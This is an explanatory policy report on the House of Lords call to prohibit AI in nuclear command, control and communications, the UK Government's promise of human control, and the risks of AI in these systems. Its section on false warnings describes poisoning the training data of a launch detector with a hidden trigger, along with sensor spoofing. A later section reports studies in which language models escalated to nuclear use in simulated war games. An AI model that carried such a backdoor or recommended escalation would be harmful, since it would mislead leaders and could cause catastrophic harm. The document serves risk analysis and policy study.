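# The House of Lords recommendation to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications

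## What the committee asked for and where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends or withholds the order. On 1 December 2023, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, recommended that the British Government seek an international ban on artificial intelligence (AI) in NC3.

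In paragraph 161 of its report, *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, the committee recommended that ministers lead international efforts to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It judged that the risks of current AI systems, and the risk that they would escalate a conflict, were "of particular concern" in nuclear command. The Ministry of Defence reprinted the recommendation in full in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

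The committee asked the Government to pursue a prohibition through diplomacy. It did not ask for a UK statute, or for Britain to give up AI in its own nuclear systems while other states kept theirs. The recommendation contains no deadline, forum or draft text, so a government could follow it fully, campaign for years and still not secure a prohibition. However, a country could hardly lead such a campaign while building what it wanted others to renounce, so in practice the recommendation somewhat constrains policy at home. Lords committees cannot compel ministers to do more than reply. In its reply in February 2024, the Government promised human control over its nuclear weapons but did not commit to a ban.

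Nuclear weapons were a side topic for the committee. The Lords set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. It was a special inquiry committee, which examines a single subject and then disbands. Its chair was Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who sits in the Lords without a party. Its main subject was autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Most of its 36 conclusions and recommendations concern those weapons and how the Ministry of Defence buys, staffs and accounts for military AI, while number 19 concerns nuclear command.

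For autonomous weapons, the committee proposed separate definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous systems and wanted to prohibit only those that could not comply with the law of armed conflict. It made no such distinctions for nuclear command, though it accepted that a ban would mean giving up some benefits. Opening the Lords debate on the report in April 2024, Lisvane conceded that machine learning could improve detection in early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and strengthen NC3 against cyberattack (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

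### Older automation and newer AI

How much a prohibition would remove depends on what counts as AI. Computers have helped process warnings of attack since the 1950s. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the software in missile early warning as rule-based. Engineers write down in advance what a launch looks like in the sensor data, the program applies those rules, and a human operator validates the result. Planners have historically preferred such systems for nuclear work because the same input always produces the same output and an engineer can trace how the program got there.

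In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of writing its rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The rules it learns are hard to work out if it is a deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of calculation. Large language models are deep neural networks trained on text. They can summarise a report or draft a plan on almost any subject, whereas a program that classifies missile tracks does one job.

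Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs as AI. By that definition, NC3 has contained AI for decades, and a prohibition would oblige states to remove working systems. If AI means machine learning only, a prohibition would mostly stop systems that states are still developing or have only begun to install. The committee heard about this difficulty in June 2023, when Christopher King of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told it that AI is "a very broad term" with many subfields, according to UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Paragraph 161 does not make clear which definition the committee intended. However, the dangers listed in the committee's summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), include compromised training data and statistical correlations that people mistake for facts. These are problems of machine learning rather than hand-written rules, which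 have no training data, so the committee most likely meant machine learning.

### From a warning to an order

The American system is the best documented, so it is the easiest one to follow a single warning through. Suppose a missile leaves its silo on the other side of the world.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Ground radars then track the object, and aircraft can fill gaps in the coverage. When the signals cross preset thresholds, software raises an alert automatically. In the US, two independent sensor systems must register the threat first, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Machine learning could help distinguish missiles from other objects. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force.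 It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that fewer false tracks reach the operators. Other programs could compare the infrared signature with those of earlier launches, or check a sensor's readings for signs of a fault. Fault detection may be the most valuable of these uses, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

The alert travels to command centres, where people and software work out what it means. The US attack-assessment system merges the raw feeds, and software calculates each missile's trajectory, its probable point of impact and the time left. Analysts check the tracks against other intelligence, and newer tools let them compare more data. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, which combines data from more than 300 sensors that previously fed separate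 systems. Image recognition can pick out mobile launchers in satellite photographs, and language software can search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of a change in nuclear posture. By this stage, the task has shifted from identifying missiles to judging what an adversary intends. Agahi doubts that AI is equally good at both, because judging a threat takes political and military context that a detection system may lack.

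Officials then have very little time to brief the leader. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, told the committee that a US president would have around 30 minutes to respond to a Russian intercontinental missile and perhaps 15 for one launched from a submarine. Software that condensed hundreds of reports into one page or display would be welcome in those minutes, but it would also shape what the leader saw. This use of AI is called decision support, in which software sorts information, assesses threats or suggests options, while a person decides.

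The leader next needs options, and command-centre software already presents possible responses and their consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to extend this to what they call adaptive targeting. Older planning relies on fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics, whereas an AI tool could continuously generate, evaluate and reorder strike options as intelligence came in. A human would still choose from the list, but a machine would have drawn it up minutes earlier.

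Once the leader has decided, the order has to reach the forces, and they have to be able to confirm that it is real. Pre-programmed systems compose an authenticated message within moments. Very-low-frequency transmitters can reach submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay orders if an attack has destroyed ground stations. AI could route messages around damaged or jammed links faster than any human operator. It could also monitor the network for intruders, a use that falls under the committee's third concession, on cyberattack.

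At the end of the chain, a crew checks the order and fires. AI could in principle replace people entirely at this stage. A state could authorise a machine in advance to launch under set conditions, which is known as pre-delegation. It could also build a "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation, wholly or partly automatically, after an attack has destroyed the leadership. King called AI pre-delegation "an extremely dangerous concept", and the published American plans rule it out.

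### The British arrangement

The UK system is smaller and has a different chain of command. The fullest public outline is in *United Kingdom* by Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once the senior official for NC3 policy at the Ministry of Defence. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and has had at least one submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. In peacetime the missiles have no targets and are at several days' notice to fire.

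Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of Britain's nuclear weapons, although in a crisis he or she may name deputies to act if he or she dies. The armed forces' only formal role in advising on a launch is to say whether an option is feasible. If the Prime Minister decides to fire, officials draft a message containing codes for the chosen targets and a launch time. The Prime Minister authenticates it at a secure site, the main one being deep under the Ministry of Defence in Whitehall. From then on, two authorised operators handle the message at every stage. It goes out to the submarine by several radio paths, at least one of which should survive a nuclear attack on the country. On board, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode it. The submarine does not reply, because a transmission could give away its position.

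Each new Prime Minister writes a letter of last resort to the commanding officer of each submarine, in case an attack kills the Prime Minister and every deputy before anyone sends an order. The officer may open it only after a long procedure to establish that such an attack has happened. The letter addresses the same danger as an automated "dead hand" system, but relies on a human instruction and a human crew.

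This outline has fewer places where AI could obviously be used than the American one. The submarine on patrol should survive a first strike, so a British leader has no need to fire while enemy missiles are still in the air, and software that saves minutes is less useful. AI could more plausibly help produce the intelligence that reaches Downing Street, prepare target packages or defend the communications network. This is inference, because nobody outside government can tell whether British NC3 uses machine learning today. The Government kept every part of the arrangement secret until 2008, and Gower, who used only public information, left out the system's architecture, locations and fall-back modes. In February 2025 a peer asked what work was under way to integrate AI into NC3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the defence minister Lord Coaker answered that the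 Government does not discuss detailed nuclear command and control matters, but said that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" had begun.

### AI in the American modernisation

The US is more open, partly because it is paying to rebuild the whole system and has to justify the spending to Congress. Saltini and colleagues report estimates of more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems in American NC3, many of them from the Cold War. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a slow move from analogue to digital technology, which makes AI easier to add but also opens the network to new kinds of cyberattack.

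US official language on AI in nuclear command has changed quickly. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise covers the president's briefing as well as the launch. Congress had already included a policy statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that executing a president's order requires positive human action.

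It is harder to establish how much AI nuclear command systems already contain. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way, but their evidence is thin. They point to work by OpenAI and Anthropic with US nuclear laboratories, but those projects concern research and risk evaluation, and the laboratories do not run the command network. They also expect a new Navy data link to use AI, though its manufacturer does not mention it. Much of the subject is secret, and they acknowledge that they had to rely on inference.

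Later accounts suggest a slower pace. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they noted progress in using it for NC3 cybersecurity. In November Agahi still described American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. She also reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. So the public record shows AI entering nuclear command first through cyber defence and the analysis of warnings, not through launch orders.

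### How far the wording reaches

Those early uses all fall under the committee's wording. A much narrower ban was possible. Johnson discussed with the committee a bill in the US Congress that would deny federal money for any launch by an automated system without meaningful human control. That bill deals only with launches, while a prohibition on the "use of AI in" NC3 would also cover the program that discards false missile tracks, the one that summarises intelligence for the leader and the one that looks for hackers. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* offers a reason for the wider scope, arguing that AI anywhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in their information, even if a human takes the final decision. But a ban that broad would also rule out all the benefits that Lisvane listed.

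The outer boundary of NC3 is also unclear. Missile maintenance falls outside it on most definitions, so under a prohibition the US Air Force could still seek a single AI interface for the maintenance data of its ageing Minuteman III missiles, a plan covered in TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. Sensors and communications are harder to classify because most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. An AI tool that the military installs on a shared radar or data link for conventional war therefore becomes part of nuclear command, even if nobody intended it to. A prohibition would have to cover these shared systems or exempt them.

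Lisvane has described the aim in two ways. When the report came out, he told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might feed into political and military decisions, and said the danger lay in "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence". That sounds like a ban on machine decisions that would still allow AI to support human ones. Four months later, he complained to the Lords that ministers would not commit to "removing AI entirely" from nuclear command. Paragraph 161 fits the later remark better.

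## How AI could make nuclear use more likely

The committee wanted such a broad ban because it feared that AI could lead states to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, "either intentionally or accidentally", according to the summary UK Parliament published with the report. The committee listed several ways this could happen. Most also appear in the oral evidence it had taken earlier that year, and some are much better supported than others.

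### False warnings

AI could most directly make nuclear use more likely by giving decision-makers wrong information. According to UK Parliament's transcript of the June 2023 session, King, the UN disarmament official, told the committee that "poisoned data" was among the familiar problems of military AI that nuclear weapons would make far more dangerous. Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which an AI system learns so that it gives wrong outputs. For example, an attacker could slip doctored examples into the data that engineers use to train a launch detector. The program would pass its tests because the examples affect only how it handles one unusual heat pattern. If the attacker later reproduced that pattern, the program would report a launch to a leader who has minutes to respond. The same method could make the program miss a real launch.

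Other attacks need no access to the training data. An attacker could spoof a sensor by sending it false signals, or use AI to forge images or messages (deepfakes). King thought that either method might make an early warning system falsely detect a nuclear strike. He added that the technology was spreading to "malicious third parties" and capable non-state groups, so an attacker might not be either of the states in the crisis.

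Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then at Fujitsu, saw little new in this. He told the committee in April 2023, according to UK Parliament's transcript, that armies have always used camouflage and misinformation against human operators, and that engineers were building defences for AI as well. That is a fair answer for a single battlefield weapon, but it is less reassuring for early warning, where one deceived program could mislead every command centre at once.

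### How much an alarm proves

A warning can also be wrong without any attacker. The committee worried that people would take an AI tool's outputs as fact "when they are statistical correlations". A machine-learning detector calculates how closely a new signal resembles its training examples. Those examples cannot include a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one, so engineers have to use test launches, space rockets and simulations. Charles Ovink, also of the UN disarmament office, told the committee in March 2023 that it was not clear anyone had a proven way to test less predictable systems of this kind. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he said that the same test may give different results on different runs, and that conditions in use may differ from those in the test.

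Even a very accurate detector would give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, that the system detects 99.9% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 10,000. Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with how likely the event was beforehand, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

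(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Over a million days, this system would on average face one attack and raise a hundred false alarms. An operator who knew only that it detected 99.9% of attacks could easily think an alarm was almost certainly real.

If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 1% to about 99%, because two unrelated false alarms would coincide on only one in 100 million days without an attack. But if the second sensor relies on the same corrupted data, it will repeat the first one's mistake, and the chance stays at 1%. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, the chance falls from 99% to about 50%.

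AI could weaken the American two-sensor rule. If one program cleans up the data from both satellites and radars, or if two programs learned from the same examples, agreement between the sensors may be much weaker evidence of an attack than it appears.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack that day might be 1 in 1,000, and the single-sensor alarm would raise it to about 91%. A leader would then have good reason to believe an alarm just when an attacker would most want to fake one.

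The best-known false alarm came from conventional software. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the US had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

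Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war, and he later said he was far from certain that the alarm was false. But he did roughly what the calculation supports. He asked how plausible such an attack was and looked for independent confirmation. His knowledge of what a first strike should look like came from outside the sensor data.

An officer today might not overrule an AI system as Petrov overruled his computer, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI and Nuclear Analysis and Recommendations* (2023), a paper by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cites studies suggesting that people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system's report of a launch, whether or not it was true. The group bases this on bias in other fields, though, and Petrov is one counterexample. The bias would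 probably be worse with a machine-learning system that had been right for years and could not explain its outputs.

AI could also have helped in 1983, since a program trained on satellite images of sunlit clouds might have dismissed the false signal before it reached Petrov. In the illustrative case, a tool that cut false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to about 9%. There would still be about ten false alarms for every true one, and the tool could only learn to dismiss the kinds of error that engineers had already recorded or imagined.

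### Less time to decide

Johnson had told the committee that a president might have 30 minutes or less to respond to a missile. Ovink accepted that AI could analyse data faster and give leaders a better understanding of the situation. But he thought it might also leave less time for decisions and so lead to misunderstanding between nuclear-weapon states.

Faster analysis would not obviously leave a leader with less time to decide. AI in a command centre does not make a missile fly faster, so if software finishes an assessment in one minute instead of five, the president gains four minutes. Johnson reported that opponents of the US bill on autonomous launch made a similar argument, saying that machine learning could speed up the flow of information to the president.

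The argument that AI is dangerous is more convincing for the days or hours before any launch. AI-enabled forces could move, find targets and strike faster, so each side would have to react faster. Johnson expected weapons operating at such speeds to reduce "the scope for deliberation and de-escalation". Either side might then make the conflict more severe without intending to, which specialists call inadvertent escalation. Staff may also use the minutes that AI saves to prepare more strike options, leaving the leader no extra time to think.

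James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe gave the committee the best reply, which was that escalation risk depends on the safeguards as well as on how fast AI can act or decide. For example, a command system could require a pause or a second opinion before anyone acts on an AI assessment. He also thought AI could help governments understand how an adversary makes decisions and would interpret their signals.

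Dear showed why such safeguards might not last. Financial markets use automatic "speed bumps" to stop errors from spreading, although a one-millisecond delay reportedly costs a trader hundreds of millions of dollars a year in competitive disadvantage. A regulator can impose a delay on every trader, but in war nobody can impose one on both sides. Black is right that speed alone does not decide the matter, but states under pressure have a reason to drop the safeguards that slow them down.

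### Arms racing and "use it or lose it"

States face the same pressure in peacetime. Johnson expected AI to spread into nuclear forces because of the advantage of moving first and the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. If a government believes its rival's command system is becoming faster, it may install its own AI before testing it properly. Because it cannot easily check the rival's progress, it will be tempted to assume the worst.

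That uncertainty could be dangerous in a crisis. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, told the committee about a RAND war game between teams that combined humans and machines. The players did not know how much the other side had handed over to automatic decision-makers, so they felt they had to get their "retaliation in first". The conflict escalated quickly. Payne was responding to Lisvane's suggestion that good intelligence about an adversary's AI might inhibit escalation, and he agreed that it could. A single tabletop exercise is weak evidence, but the pressure to strike first is familiar from the history of deterrence.

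King argued that a government that fears interference with its NC3 may think it must use its nuclear weapons now or lose the ability to use them. This can happen even if no attack has occurred or is possible. A suspicious fault in a communications link might be enough, particularly if an AI monitoring tool had labelled it an intrusion. This is a failure of crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that it must.

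The pressure to fire early would vary by country. It would be stronger for a state with vulnerable land-based missiles than for Britain, whose patrolling submarine should survive a first strike.

### Machines with authority to launch

Pre-delegating launch authority to a machine would remove even the chance that a person might recognise a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. King acknowledged that pre-delegation "might temporarily bolster deterrence", but said it ultimately increased the risk of accidental or mistaken nuclear use.

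There is a serious argument that a dead hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if the leadership is killed, could make nuclear use less likely. An enemy could no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the leadership, and a leader who faced a doubtful warning might be calmer, since there would be no need to fire before the missiles landed. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. By most accounts, once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it would check for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, then pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, who would still have to take the last step themselves.

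A fully automatic version would lose that check. With the illustrative rates above, a machine that fired on any alarm from one sensor would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Requiring the machine to detect nuclear explosions on home soil before firing would be much safer than relying on a missile warning, but it would still depend on sensors that could fail or be fooled, and its makers could never test it in the conditions it was built for. This danger has the clearest causal chain of all the committee's fears, but nuclear planners seem less inclined to adopt this use of AI than any other.

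### Language models in simulated crises

When the committee took evidence, almost nobody had tested how AI systems behave in nuclear crises. Researchers have since run many such tests on large language models. An early paper, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five models through a war game. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use.

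*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most widely reported of the newer experiments, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model had to assess the crisis, predict its opponent's move, and then choose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

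At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower, though still very high, level of escalation, but a rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents raised it to full war.

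Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won 75% of those. Missile warnings also come with deadlines, so this may be Payne's most relevant result for NC3. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

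The game's rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action each turn generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. This makes it less surprising that no model made a concession.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found some support for this explanation. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, let AI players set their own goals in a border crisis between nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

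A much larger experiment produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and wording and asking every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, while nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

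Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 individual choices each. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, rules and scenarios.

Inconsistency may be the bigger problem for decision support. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The models answered one-off multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison,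 so nobody knows whether a group of experts would have been more consistent.

The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. In the evenly balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. These launch rates are weak evidence about real crises, because the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The effect of language is more troubling, because a government could get different advice from the same model about the same crisis just by asking in another language.

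In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between AI models show how the models behave, not how human leaders would. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested, and if correct, it would matter for any government that used such a model as an adviser.

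None of these experiments tested a real NC3 system or put a human between the model and the decision. They did not measure how often a missile detector gives false alarms or whether an intrusion monitor works. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such models to advise strategists. The experiments give good reason to distrust language models as a source of nuclear options, at least until someone shows that their advice is stable, but almost no reason to ban a program that sorts missile tracks.

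### Dangers from outside nuclear command

Prohibiting AI in NC3 systems would not stop anyone from using AI to attack them. King found this prospect "equally as worrisome" as AI in weapon systems. An attacker could use AI to find weaknesses in command software, imitate a trusted user or forge sensor data, and old rule-based systems could be vulnerable too. A complete ban might even increase the risk by denying defenders AI tools for detecting intruders.

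The other large gap is AI in conventional weapons. Johnson urged the Government to study "conventional counterforce weapons", non-nuclear weapons that can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. AI could help them by picking out mobile launchers in satellite images, guiding missiles or coordinating large groups of drones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Problem Analysis and Policy Recommendations* similarly warns that AI-assisted surveillance could reduce the deterrent value of nuclear stockpiles. A state that feared losing its weapons this way might disperse them, put them on higher alert or authorise commanders to fire sooner, even if its own command system used no AI.

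Britain would be vulnerable through its submarines. Payne told the committee that AI might make possible a "submersible shoal" of underwater drones that could stay at sea indefinitely. If these drones could find and follow the submarine on patrol, a British prime minister would face the "use it or lose it" pressure that the fleet is meant to avoid. Paragraph 161 would not prohibit such drones, because they would belong to an adversary's conventional navy.

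## A full prohibition or a promise of human control

The Government answered the committee's nuclear recommendation in three sentences. In paragraph 43 of its February 2024 reply, the Ministry of Defence repeated a public commitment to keep Britain's nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make the same commitment and would keep taking part in international talks on the strategic risks of AI.

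Ministers neither accepted nor rejected a prohibition. Earlier in the same document, they said plainly that the Government "does not agree" with the committee about defining autonomous weapons, but on nuclear command they restated existing policy. That policy dates from June 2022, when the ministry published its Defence AI Strategy and a policy statement called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

The word "political" means that political leaders must be in charge, not just any human. That excludes giving a machine authority to launch, and it would also exclude leaving the decision to a duty officer using software. "At all times" leaves no exception for war. The promise arguably also excludes a machine that blocks an order, since a prime minister whose orders do not get through is not in control.

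In promising human control, the Government did not say how much a prime minister must know, how much time he or she must be given to think, or whether anyone must be able to check the software. Its phrase "regardless of any use of AI" allows for AI in nuclear systems without confirming that there is any. Parliament has no agreed way to find out whether ministers have kept the promise, and a later government could drop it because it is policy, not law.

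Britain also made a broader promise in a 2022 working paper with France and the US, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Jack Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, quoted it in a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association. Because it covers informing a decision, the promise extends to early warning and intelligence. The Government left the word "informing" out of its reply to the Lords.

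### The argument in Parliament

Lisvane gave the Government's reply as a whole "two cheers" when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament. He acknowledged that ministers accepted human control of nuclear command, but complained that they would not commit to removing AI from it. Given the "potentially apocalyptic consequences", he thought they should "at least" lead international efforts towards a prohibition.

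The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who replied, did not really answer Lisvane's question, which was about AI anywhere in nuclear command. He spoke instead about machines that launch weapons. He agreed that "autonomous nuclear weapons" were a troubling thought, and called on other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to human political control.

Lisvane was also the only speaker who argued for the prohibition. Lord Hamilton, a committee member and former defence minister, wanted human control to remain "an element in the whole use of nuclear weapons", which is closer to the Government's position than to paragraph 161. Lord Stevens of Birmingham praised the committee for reasserting human control and did not mention a ban. Even peers who liked the report seem to have read it as a call for human control of nuclear weapons, which ministers had already accepted.

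Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, but the policy did not change. Parallel Parliament records that in February 2025 Coaker declined to discuss nuclear command but repeated the promise of human political control almost word for word.

### Four uses of AI under the two rules

The practical difference between the two positions is easiest to see in particular uses of AI.

| Use of AI | What an error could do | Full prohibition | Human political control alone |
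|---|---|---|---|
| Authorises a launch | Start a nuclear war that no leader ordered | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Scores an incoming attack | Convince a leader that a false alarm is real, or that a real attack is false | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Routes messages | Delay or lose an order, including an order to stop | Forbids it | Allows it if leaders' orders still get through |
| Predicts equipment faults | Take a working radar out of service, or miss a broken one | Forbids it on NC3 equipment | Allows it |

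The two rules fully match only on launch authority. They differ most seriously on attack scoring, in which software estimates the probability that sensor readings show a real attack. Under the Government's promise, that estimate could be the first thing a prime minister sees. A prohibition would remove the estimate even if the AI software producing it were more accurate than the software it replaced.

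Thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks discussed such uses at a February 2025 workshop, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and thought it could make weapons safer. They worried most about planning, targeting and decision support. They considered AI most useful for tasks with clear measures of success, real data and human oversight, and riskiest where the stakes were high and those conditions were missing.

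The participants put early warning among the low-stakes uses, apparently because they had in mind rule-based programs that merge streams of data. By their own test, a machine-learning score for an incoming attack belongs with the riskier uses, because nobody has real data on a nuclear attack and a leader would have only minutes to question the score.

Fault prediction passes the test easily. If a program wrongly predicts that a part will fail, an engineer can inspect the part, and the mistake wastes some time and perhaps a spare. A prohibition would apply to this use rather arbitrarily, because it would stop engineers from using the program on a warning radar but probably not on a missile.

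A prime minister controls the weapons only if orders, including an order to cancel, arrive on time and unaltered. Software that only picks the best radio path for a message can do limited harm in the British system, because officers on the submarine authenticate the message themselves. If AI also took over authentication, a forged order might get through even though no AI had decided to launch. A government that took human control seriously would therefore need to restrict some uses of AI far removed from the launch decision.

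### Why human control might be enough

The first argument for promising human control, rather than prohibiting AI entirely, is that AI has benefits in early warning, intelligence and cyber defence, as Lisvane conceded. A state could keep all of these benefits and still forbid a machine to launch nuclear weapons.

A ban's scope would also be hard to define. Stevens told the Lords that regulating AI as a separate category of weapon would be a "category mistake", because AI is a spectrum of general-purpose technologies. The ministry made a similar point when explaining why it could not publish its total spending on AI, comparing the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. Neither was talking about nuclear command, but a ban there would face the same problem, and a broadly drafted ban would cover the rule-based software already used in early warning.

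Specialists disagree about whether nuclear command already contains AI. The workshop participants thought that parts of it did, mainly early warning and signals processing. Three months after the federation published their views, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. These views are hard to reconcile unless they rest on different definitions of AI. A rule about human control largely avoids this dispute because it concerns who gives the order, not what kind of software is used.

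The Government has never given its reasons for not seeking a nuclear prohibition. Its reasons for refusing to define autonomous weapons are probably a good guide. It feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty, that a ban would cover systems because of what they could do in theory, even if the armed forces had them under control, and that adversaries would use the law to constrain Britain while ignoring it themselves.

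These worries are weaker for nuclear command than for drones. Britain gains less from faster warning than states with vulnerable missiles do, so it would give up less under a prohibition. Stevens opposed broad regulation of military AI but called nuclear weapons a "paradigmatic case for restraint".

### The picture behind the order

Suppose a leader receives a one-page briefing during a crisis. It gives a 95% chance that an attack is under way and lists three responses. Software selected which reports to include, calculated the 95% and ranked the responses. A human will still make the decision, as the Government's promise of human control requires, but the leader has little independent basis for refusing to act.

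King had told the committee in June 2023 that even with human control over nuclear use, it was essential for decision-makers to have accurate information and as much time as possible, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The Government adopted the part about control, but its reply contains no commitment on information or time.

Shanahan has developed the argument furthest. In his 2025 article, he warned that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were told, because much of that information would come from intelligence, surveillance and conventional military systems. A small error in one system could grow as other systems built on it. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said he was more concerned about AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions than about a machine with launch authority.

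Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, reached a similar view. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he called the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". By August, in the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), he was calling it "woefully insufficient". He pointed to March 2026 testimony from the head of US Strategic Command, who said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped staff analyse vast streams of data. This use could affect much of what a president hears, even though it does not give AI launch authority.

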